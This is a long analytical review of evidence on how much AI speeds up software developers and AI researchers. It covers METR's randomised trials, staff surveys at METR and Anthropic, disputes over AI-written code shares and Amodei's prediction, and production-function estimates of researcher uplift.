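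In other ways, contests make research look easier than it is at a lab. A speedrunner can test an idea in a couple of minutes, and one whom METR interviewed said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". Testing whether a change to a frontier model's main training run works may cost millions of dollars in computing. Agents that rely on trying hundreds of variants would be at a disadvantage there. They should do better at making a finished model run faster or improving the scaffold around it, where tests are cheap.

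## Randomised trials and surveys of developers and researchers

A randomised trial can measure how much AI changes people's own work, whereas public records of optimisation contests don't separate what people did from what their agents did. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. People still cite that mismatch as a reason to doubt self-reports from staff at AI companies.

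### Sixteen developers and 246 issues

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks of up to two hours that they wanted to do on the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer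 asked for.

The developers defined the issues before the coin flip, so writing more code could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found that AI raised these by 14–51%. But a developer with AI may write longer code to do the same job, or split one change into three. That probably happened here too. Relative to the forecast size of the issue, developers wrote 47% more lines when they could use AI, which would have looked like a large gain in a study that counted lines.

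Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial only just rules out that AI made no difference, but it is strong evidence against the large gains that people expected. The raw difference was 34%, but the issues where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

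Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked outside experts, whose forecasts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier AI labs, predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each issue would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect). They could generally tell long issues from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time an issue took.

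### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled recordings of developers working on 74 issues, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

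Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Sixteen people are too few to test these explanations separately, and Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative.

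Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from more varied projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

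AI now cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. They run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

METR doesn't trust either estimate, because developers had become much less willing to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would make them do half of their tasks without it. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

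In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it measures a 5% cut. Over all ten tasks, the time falls from 20 hours to 14.5, a cut of 27.5%.

METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals. Developers who ran several agents at once often couldn't say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, describes METR's overall result as a speed-up of about 6%. It gets to 20% with assumptions that deliberately favour high speed-ups.

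According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), recent models materially speed up developers, but this kind of trial is "now unreliable" for measuring by how much. METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter experiments for higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, although the first trial was meant to avoid such artificial tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer withhold individual tasks, but those who hate working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

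### A task that is five times faster and barely worth doing

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the time saved on tasks that people had chosen in advance. As AI improves, people choose different tasks, and it becomes less clear what "more productive" means.

Suppose a researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week getting an agent to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. AI made that job five times faster, but the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it, because the dashboard is only about as useful as three hours of ordinary work. If AI makes no difference to the other 38 hours, the same week's tasks would have taken 48 hours without it, so the researcher is 1.2 times as fast. But the week's work is only as valuable as 41 ordinary hours, or about 1.03 times the value of a week without AI.

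METR calls something that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". A few such tasks can greatly raise the speedup people report. In an example from METR, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That person can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters.

METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. One is how much faster people can do the tasks they did before AI, and another is how much faster they do the tasks they have now. The third, the gain in value, should normally lie in between:

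uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

For example, an engineer might spend half of an eight-hour day on documents, which take an hour each, and half on code changes, which take five hours each. If AI cuts a code change to one hour, the engineer's daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a code change to four of each.

The same engineer using the same tool has a different productivity uplift depending on what is measured. Work that used to fill an eight-hour day would now take 4.8 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/4.8, or 1.67. The work the engineer now does in eight hours would previously have taken 24, so the uplift on new tasks is 24/8, or 3. To measure the value of the work, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of code changes and takes the square root, assuming that each is worth more when there are plenty of the other. This value has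 grown 2.24 times.

The ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this, and METR acknowledges that such misjudgements could reverse the ordering.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students and founders, to try to separate AI's effect on how fast they worked from its effect on the value they produced. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

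That spread suggests that value is hard to judge. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. They also estimated what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the two answers often didn't match.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had each given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of the answers from another two and knew too little to judge two more. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was mostly in quantity.

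METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for overconfidence. AI may also be less useful for their work.

Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in the trial believed something similar about the tools of that period, even though AI was slowing them down. The survey's respondents did different work, so they may have been right, but agreement between surveys is weak evidence when people in both could be making the same mistake. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

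### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its own staff about productivity several times. To make the results comparable, the table gives a 100% gain as 2x.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
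| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 people from research teams | Median about 4x |

Anthropic's August 2025 survey of its staff covered work in general and wasn't tied to a new model. Staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work. Anthropic also found that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Speed and value are most likely to differ for this kind of work.

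For its survey on Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited participants mainly from the 30 people who used Claude Code the most. Participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would count as evidence against a dangerous level of capability if the median estimate was below 3x and fewer than half of participants thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. The median was 2x, and no participant thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. A few very high estimates raised the mean above 3x.

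Todd gives the figures for Opus 4.6 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The mean was lower than the mean for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was the better model. With 16 or 18 people, one or two enthusiasts can move the mean that much.

In the smaller of two surveys about Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the scaffold. Respondents said its main weaknesses included managing vague week-long tasks and checking its own results.

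The larger survey, a March poll of 130 people, is the source of the well-known 4x figure. Respondents estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The question's wording should rule out Cadillac tasks. If people followed it exactly, they reported uplift on old tasks, and by METR's ordering the gain in value would be at least as large. But METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys tend to think of their current tasks. The phrase "kinds of projects" also leaves some room for this, because a researcher on the same project may now make twenty charts where three used to be enough.

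Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower" than 4x. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Early impressions at Anthropic had also been too favourable. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it was unlikely to find cases where staff had underrated the model.

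### METR's criticism

In May 2026, METR criticised how Anthropic had used the Opus 4.6 survey to argue that the model could not automate AI research. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the survey's lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR also considered 16 people a small sample, though it rated this a minor problem.

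The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a risk level, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic contacted five people whose first answers implied a higher risk, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

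METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, given the results of its 2025 trial. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what people might eventually get out of a model the respondents had barely used.

The faults in the wording and the follow-ups would make the model look less capable, while the error METR found in 2025 made AI look more useful. So answers in a staff survey are not necessarily too favourable to AI. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based this mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research.

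METR suggests that future surveys use neutral wording and let people give any percentage. For productivity, it recommends asking about value and asking managers, who may have a more realistic view of what their teams produce.

### Lower estimates from outside

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave much lower figures than Anthropic's staff. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast by the start of April, up from 1.4 times in January. Engineering here includes deciding what to build and meeting other engineers. He estimates that AI made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

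These are estimates of how much faster people would have to work at everything to make up for losing AI. Greenblatt thinks the same people might answer anywhere from 3 to 20 times if asked how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. If he is right, someone could truthfully report 4x in a survey when the gain by the first measure is 1.6 times, and much of the disagreement is about what the number means.

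Greenblatt also lowers his estimate because code written with AI is often sloppier, and sometimes nobody fully understands how it works. These problems matter less in research than in products, because experiments tend to be small and self-contained.

After Anthropic published its 4x figure, Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.75x for engineering and 1.55x for all of a researcher's work. He also suspected that the Anthropic employees who had thought most about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Todd reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, has a similar estimate. Neither Greenblatt nor the team had measured anything inside a lab, so their agreement adds little evidence. Kwa estimates a gain of more than 2x from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge.

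### Does the 2025 gap apply to lab staff?

There is more than one way to adjust Anthropic's 4x for the error found in METR's trial. Developers in the trial believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had actually raised it to 119%. The error is 39 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5.

Someone who reports a 4x gain believes that AI has cut the time their work takes to 25% of what it was. Adding 39 points makes it 64%, a gain of about 1.6 times. Multiplying by 1.5 instead makes it about 37%, a gain of 2.7 times. The first result happens to match Greenblatt's estimate, but one trial gives no reason to prefer it to the second. METR knows of no other study that compared what the same people believed and achieved on the same measure.

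The slowdown probably doesn't carry over to lab staff in 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded only half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The issues in the trial took two hours on average, so developers were giving the AI work near the limit of its ability. With so many failures, checking the AI's work can easily use up the time it saves. Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks at the same success rate. Lab researchers also start many small experiments from scratch, while the developers in the trial worked on huge, old projects they knew very well.

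The tendency to overestimate the speedup is more likely to carry over to frontier labs. The developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster after weeks of using the tools, so experience alone didn't correct them. Using several agents at once should make it even harder to judge how long a task would have taken by hand, and people at a lab have a reason to think well of their own company's model. Estimates can now also be wrong because they treat a gain in speed as an equal gain in value. The two gains were about the same in the trial, where developers didn't seem to change what they worked on because of AI. They can differ greatly at a lab in 2026, and the 2025 result can't be used to estimate the difference.

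A developer can easily mistake a slight loss for a slight gain, but is unlikely to be wrong about whether a two-day job now takes two hours. Misjudgement is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gain that Anthropic's staff report. They probably do get much more done than they would without AI, though the gain in useful research is probably well below fourfold.

A lab could learn more by taking AI away from a random selection of its researchers for a month and comparing their progress with their colleagues'. METR has proposed something similar to make survey answers more honest, in which respondents would have some chance of actually losing their AI tools for a month. But the more useful AI is, the more progress the lab would lose by running such an experiment.

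## Claims about the share of code written by AI

Executives often quote the share of their company's code that AI writes. Companies can calculate this share from their own records, which is much easier than measuring how much faster people work with AI. Measuring speed requires withholding AI from some workers or trusting workers' own estimates.

### The public figures

Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was writing more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, 2024). The share rose to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Several of the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026).

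| Company | Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | Pichai | Over 25% | New code |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Satya Nadella, CEO | About 30% | Code at the company |
| Google | 2025 | Pichai | About 30% | Code that uses AI-generated suggestions |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Dario Amodei, CEO | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
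| Google | Autumn 2025 | Pichai, looking back in April 2026 | 50% | New code |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | A spokesperson | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | 100% | Cherny's own code |
| OpenAI | January 2026 | "roon", a pseudonymous researcher | 100% | The researcher's own code |
| Google | April 2026 | Pichai | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
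| Anthropic | May 2026 | The company | Over 80% | Lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | By mid-2026 | Company leaders | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |

The engineers who report 100% are presumably right about their own work, but that doesn't mean the figure holds across their companies. Cherny also said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of Anthropic, while the company's spokesperson put it at 70–90%. Cherny's team builds Anthropic's coding agent, so its members probably use it more than almost anyone else.

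A company-wide figure of about 80% also circulates for OpenAI, apparently without a public definition of what it counts. OpenAI has said more about how many of its staff use agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly everyone at the company used its Codex agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, gives the figure as 98% of employees and points out that all the data come from OpenAI. These employees include lawyers, who can use Codex every day without adding code to OpenAI's codebase.

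Outside the leading labs the shares are lower. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which estimated that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, respondents who all already used AI at work estimated that it had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In another survey, two thirds of 200 managers put AI's share of their organisations' weekly code output at 51–75%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging such numbers, because each describes different people and code.

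### How a line gets attributed to AI

Programmers keep their code in version-control software, which records who submitted each line but not whether a person or an AI wrote it. To calculate the AI share, a company needs extra records. For example, a code editor can log each AI suggestion that a programmer accepts, and an AI agent can sign the changes it makes.

Both methods miscount some code. If an engineer asks a chatbot for a function and pastes the answer into a file, the records may list the code as the engineer's. If an agent renames a variable throughout a program, it may get credit for thousands of lines that a person wrote. When an agent improves a program by deleting 500 lines, a count of added lines leaves out that work.

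Engineers' edits also complicate the count. If an agent drafts a 100-line function and an engineer rewrites 20 of the lines, a line-by-line count credits AI with 80 lines. A company that labels whole changes by whether an agent took part would credit it with all 100. Sonar's wording, "generated or significantly assisted", would probably also cover all 100. Google describes its 75% as code that AI generates and engineers approve, which leaves unclear how it counts lines that engineers have altered.

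The share of code written by AI counts every line equally, whether it came from autocomplete or an agent. Autocomplete offers to finish what a programmer has started typing. The programmer has already decided what to write, so accepting the suggestion saves a few seconds. An agent that writes a whole feature may save hours. In 2025 Pichai was still talking about code that used AI suggestions. In April 2026 he described Google's way of working as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's share tripled in eighteen months, and the typical AI-written line probably also came to represent more work.

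Some code has no author in the ordinary sense. Programs have long produced other programs' code from templates, and these files can be very long. A company can leave them in the total or take them out, and the choice matters a good deal. Say that a team merges 10,000 lines in a week, of which AI wrote 8,000, older tools generated 1,200 and people typed 800. Then

AI's share of all merged lines = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

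AI's share of lines written by AI or by people = 8,000 / (8,000 + 800) = 91%

If the team also used AI to write 10,000 lines of scripts and experiments that it never merged, AI's share of all the code written would be 18,000 / 20,000, or 90%, while its share of merged code would still be 80%.

Anthropic defines its figure more carefully than the others do. Its "over 80%" is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The figure is conservative because the total includes generated files, which count as not written by Claude, as do any of Claude's lines that the company's attribution system misses. Anthropic says its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, so the two figures are compatible. For research engineering, the wider count is arguably more relevant, since a researcher may write a lot of code to test an idea and merge none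 of it.

### Why 80% can mean any saving at all

It is tempting to turn a share into a speed-up directly. If AI writes a share s of the lines, people have only 1 − s of them left to write, which suggests

coding speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Dividing 1 by the share of code that people still write gives a speedup of 5 times when AI writes 80% of the code, and 10 times when it writes 90%. But this calculation relies on three unsafe assumptions: that every line takes the same effort, that AI's code takes no time to request or check, and that people would otherwise have written all of it themselves.

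In this example, three engineers each build a feature that would take 40 hours by hand, and AI writes 80% of the lines each one merges. The hours are made up.

| | Writing the other 20% | Instructing the AI | Checking and fixing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4x |
| Engineer B | 16 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 1.25x |
| Engineer C | 20 | 6 | 18 | 44 | 0.9x |

Engineer A is building something standard with good tests, and the AI rarely gets it wrong. Engineer B's feature has a small, difficult core, so the fifth of the code that B writes by hand accounts for much of the original work. Engineer C is working in a large old codebase and spends so long correcting the AI's code that writing everything by hand would have been quicker. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were in roughly the same situation as C. They wrote more lines when they could use AI but still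 took longer.

The third assumption fails when people make things they would otherwise have done without. An engineer who used to write 2,000 lines a month might still write 2,000 and have an agent add another 8,000 for dashboards and small tools. AI's share is then 80%, but the engineer writes as much as before. The share would also be 80% if total output stayed at 2,000 lines and the agent wrote 1,600 of them, but only in this second case has AI taken over most of the old work. Telling the two cases apart also requires knowing how much code each engineer now merges, which Anthropic reports separately.

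Even if the simple formula held, raising the AI-written share of code from 80% to 90% would make little difference to an engineer's overall speed. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, then by Amdahl's law the engineer works 1.67 times as fast overall with an 80% share and 1.82 times as fast with a 90% share.

Google's Sundar Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that about 30% of the company's code used AI suggestions, and that the company estimated the resulting gain in engineering speed at about 10%. He called the speed gain the more important number, but hard to measure. The two figures are roughly consistent. If engineers spend a third of their time writing code and AI does 30% of that work with no effort from them, they save a tenth of their time and work about 1.1 times as fast. The same ratio is not a reliable guide to the 75% figure from 2026, because agents now also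 run tests and find bugs, which saves engineers work that the share of code doesn't measure.

### Amodei's prediction

Amodei made the best-known forecast about AI's share of code in a March 2025 interview. He said that the world was probably three to six months away from AI "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He said people would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

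Amodei didn't say whose code his prediction covered. If he meant all the code in the world, the prediction clearly failed. In September 2025, two reporters at The Information asked Claude to assess it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but no industry figure from that time comes near 90%. Google, which had its own models and plenty of reason to use them, was at 50% that autumn. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the AI start-up Julius AI, told The Information that 90% might be right for the visible parts of websites and apps, but that the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

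Amodei defended the prediction as a claim about Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. In September he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at the company, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. News articles reported the "absolutely true" answer.

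A little over seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it had not come true even at Anthropic. Based on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood Research believed that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, and more like 50% on average across the company. It thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, but that few people who heard the claim would have understood it that way.

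Redwood Research's 50% was an outsider's estimate, and its author had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. Still, Amodei's clarification is much closer to that estimate than to "absolutely true". Redwood Research guessed that the AI-written share of merged code would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's prediction, or between December 2025 and June 2026.

Anthropic's later figures are close to that guess. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, the spokesperson gave a range of 70–90%. In May, after fourteen months, Claude's share of merged lines was over 80%. For the share to reach 90% with generated files excluded, about half of the lines not credited to Claude would have to be generated files or lines by Claude that Anthropic's system missed. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown. The prediction was therefore at least several months too early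 for Anthropic, but it was right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its size.

The twelve-month prediction is harder to judge because Amodei said only that the world "may" reach that point. Redwood Research notes that people often misquote this as a firm expectation. Some engineers had stopped writing code by hand within the year, but Anthropic as a whole apparently had not, and most other companies were far from doing so.

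Redwood Research objected more to the defence of the prediction than to the prediction itself. It concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's casual statements on such questions, because Amodei has reasons to make AI progress look fast and past forecasts look right. It asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more formal document and explain what the number included. Anthropic's account of the May figure largely meets that request, though nobody outside the company can check the count.

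### A dispute over what 90% would be worth

Redwood Research also guessed that AI could write 90% of Anthropic's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive. It reasoned that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code, which raises AI's share of the code but adds little to what the company achieves.

A reader objected in a comment that developers at a good company are responsible for whatever they merge, however they produced it. The reader argued that for 90% of merged code to be worth so little, its quality would have to have fallen a lot, and said they would have been surprised by a gain of less than 4 times.

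The quality of merged code had slipped somewhat. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than people's in late 2025, when this exchange took place, and roughly as good by mid-2026. Some staff disagree. Well-written code can also be unimportant. A tidy web page for browsing experiment results may pass review easily and save its author ten minutes a week. By Amdahl's law, the reader's figure also requires coding to take up at least three quarters of an engineer's time. Redwood Research's guess therefore seems reasonable for 2025, and it doesn't depend on the code being bad.

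### What the trend is evidence of

Redwood Research still thinks AI's share of merged lines has some predictive value and is worth tracking, because it is much easier to measure than the speed-up itself. A low share is probably more informative than a high one. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code, so it can't have been saving engineers much time by writing code for them. By May 2026 the share was high enough that a large saving was possible.

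The companies can also argue that people decide whether to accept the code. Engineers who found an agent only a hindrance would presumably stop using it, and the share of code written by AI has kept rising at Google and Anthropic. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. Its engineers have also merged far more code and reported large productivity gains over the same period, and these are different kinds of evidence. Google says that people and agents finished a complicated code migration, which moves a program from one system to another, six times faster than was possible a year earlier. This does measure speed, but it covers only one project, of a kind that involves a lot of repetitive rewriting.

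People also have other reasons to use AI, which weakens this argument. Redwood Research mentions that staff may use it as much as possible to learn what it can do, or to test their employer's product. Some companies set targets. Meta, for example, wanted 65% of its engineers to be using AI for more than three quarters of the code they submit in 2026. Once managers ask for a high share, the share mostly shows that people are following instructions. According to a Chinese summary, 新浪网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), the news site 404 Media reported in June 2026 that Google's management was promoting AI coding while a number of its engineers questioned how useful it was in practice.

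The companies that report the highest shares also sell coding tools. Pichai announced the 75% figure in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), a post for the conference where Google presents its products to business customers. Nolan also notes that people in the industry have reasons to exaggerate what their own tools can do. The figures may still be accurate, and Anthropic's conservative definition is some evidence of care. But a company can choose among several defensible definitions and decide when to publish, so it can make the number look good without saying anything untrue.

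OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it expects a smaller speedup in overall progress because research has many other bottlenecks.

The share of code written by AI also cannot reflect further model improvements once it reaches 100%, and Cherny's was already at 100% with Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2026 Pichai said that the percentage had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead, as Fraga reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

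## What eight times more code implies about research output

The amount of code each engineer produces has no upper limit, unlike the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work longer on its own.

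Anthropic says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity and not quality, but it doesn't say how large the overstatement is. In July 2026, Kwa of METR estimated from the figure that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a best guess of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

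### From lines of code to research

A production function is a formula that takes the amounts of the things needed to make something and gives the amount made. A bakery's might take bakers and ovens and give loaves per day. Kwa's takes code and everything else researchers do, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues, and gives the amount of useful research. The most common kind, called Cobb-Douglas, is

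research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets it to one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when Kwa asked them. Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work at all. In this formula, researchers do best to keep spending half of their time on coding however fast it gets, so the amount of other work doesn't change. Only the code term grows, and

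researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

In Kwa's formula, a researcher with 8 times the code and the same amount of everything else achieves as much as one who works 2.83 times as fast at everything. This is higher than the 1.78 times that Amdahl's law gives for coding 8 times faster, because Kwa's formula lets the extra code make up for some of the other work.

The result depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. If that share was one third, the uplift is 8^(1/3), or 2, and if it was two thirds, the uplift is 4. Kwa admits to substantial uncertainty about β and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

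### Why the answer barely moves

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a fixed value for how well code can replace other work, but nobody has measured that value. Kwa therefore tries a more general production function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the same as Cobb-Douglas when σ = 1. At low σ the two inputs are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other, while at high σ one can easily replace the other.

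If g is the coding speed-up per hour, and researchers always divide their time in the most productive way, then

researcher uplift = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

increase in code = g^σ / uplift^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published the increase in code but not g. Kwa picks a value of σ, finds the g that would lead researchers to write 8 times as much code, and calculates the uplift from that g. With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, the first equation becomes uplift = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes 8 = g²/uplift. Together they give g² = 4g + 4, so g is 4.83 and the uplift is 2.91.

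| σ | Researcher uplift | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | About 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

The coding speed-up in this table varies by a factor of 27, but the uplift stays between about 2.6 and 3.1. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to write more of it, so they would write 8 times as much only if coding had become enormously faster, and they would spend most of the time they saved on other things. If code is a good substitute, they shift most of their working day to coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code.

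This stability is partly luck. The estimate depends least on σ when code output has grown about 7.4-fold (the square of the mathematical constant e), and 8 is close to that. Anthropic's output has grown since. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of a company report, reports that engineers now make 5.1 times as many commits (recorded changes to the code) as in December 2025. Kwa puts lines per person in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the old level. If lines have grown in step with commits, they are now at about 13 times the old level, and the same equations would give an uplift from 3.1 at σ = 0.5 to 4.2 at σ = 2.

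Other counts have risen even faster. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 in September. But this count covers the whole company, which has been hiring quickly, and a change can be any size.

### What strict complements would rule out

At σ = 0, an eightfold increase in useful code is impossible in the model. Research then needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so 8 times as much useful code would require 8 times as much of the other work. Researchers who used to spend half their time on that other work could at most double it, even if coding took no time, so their code output could at most double too.

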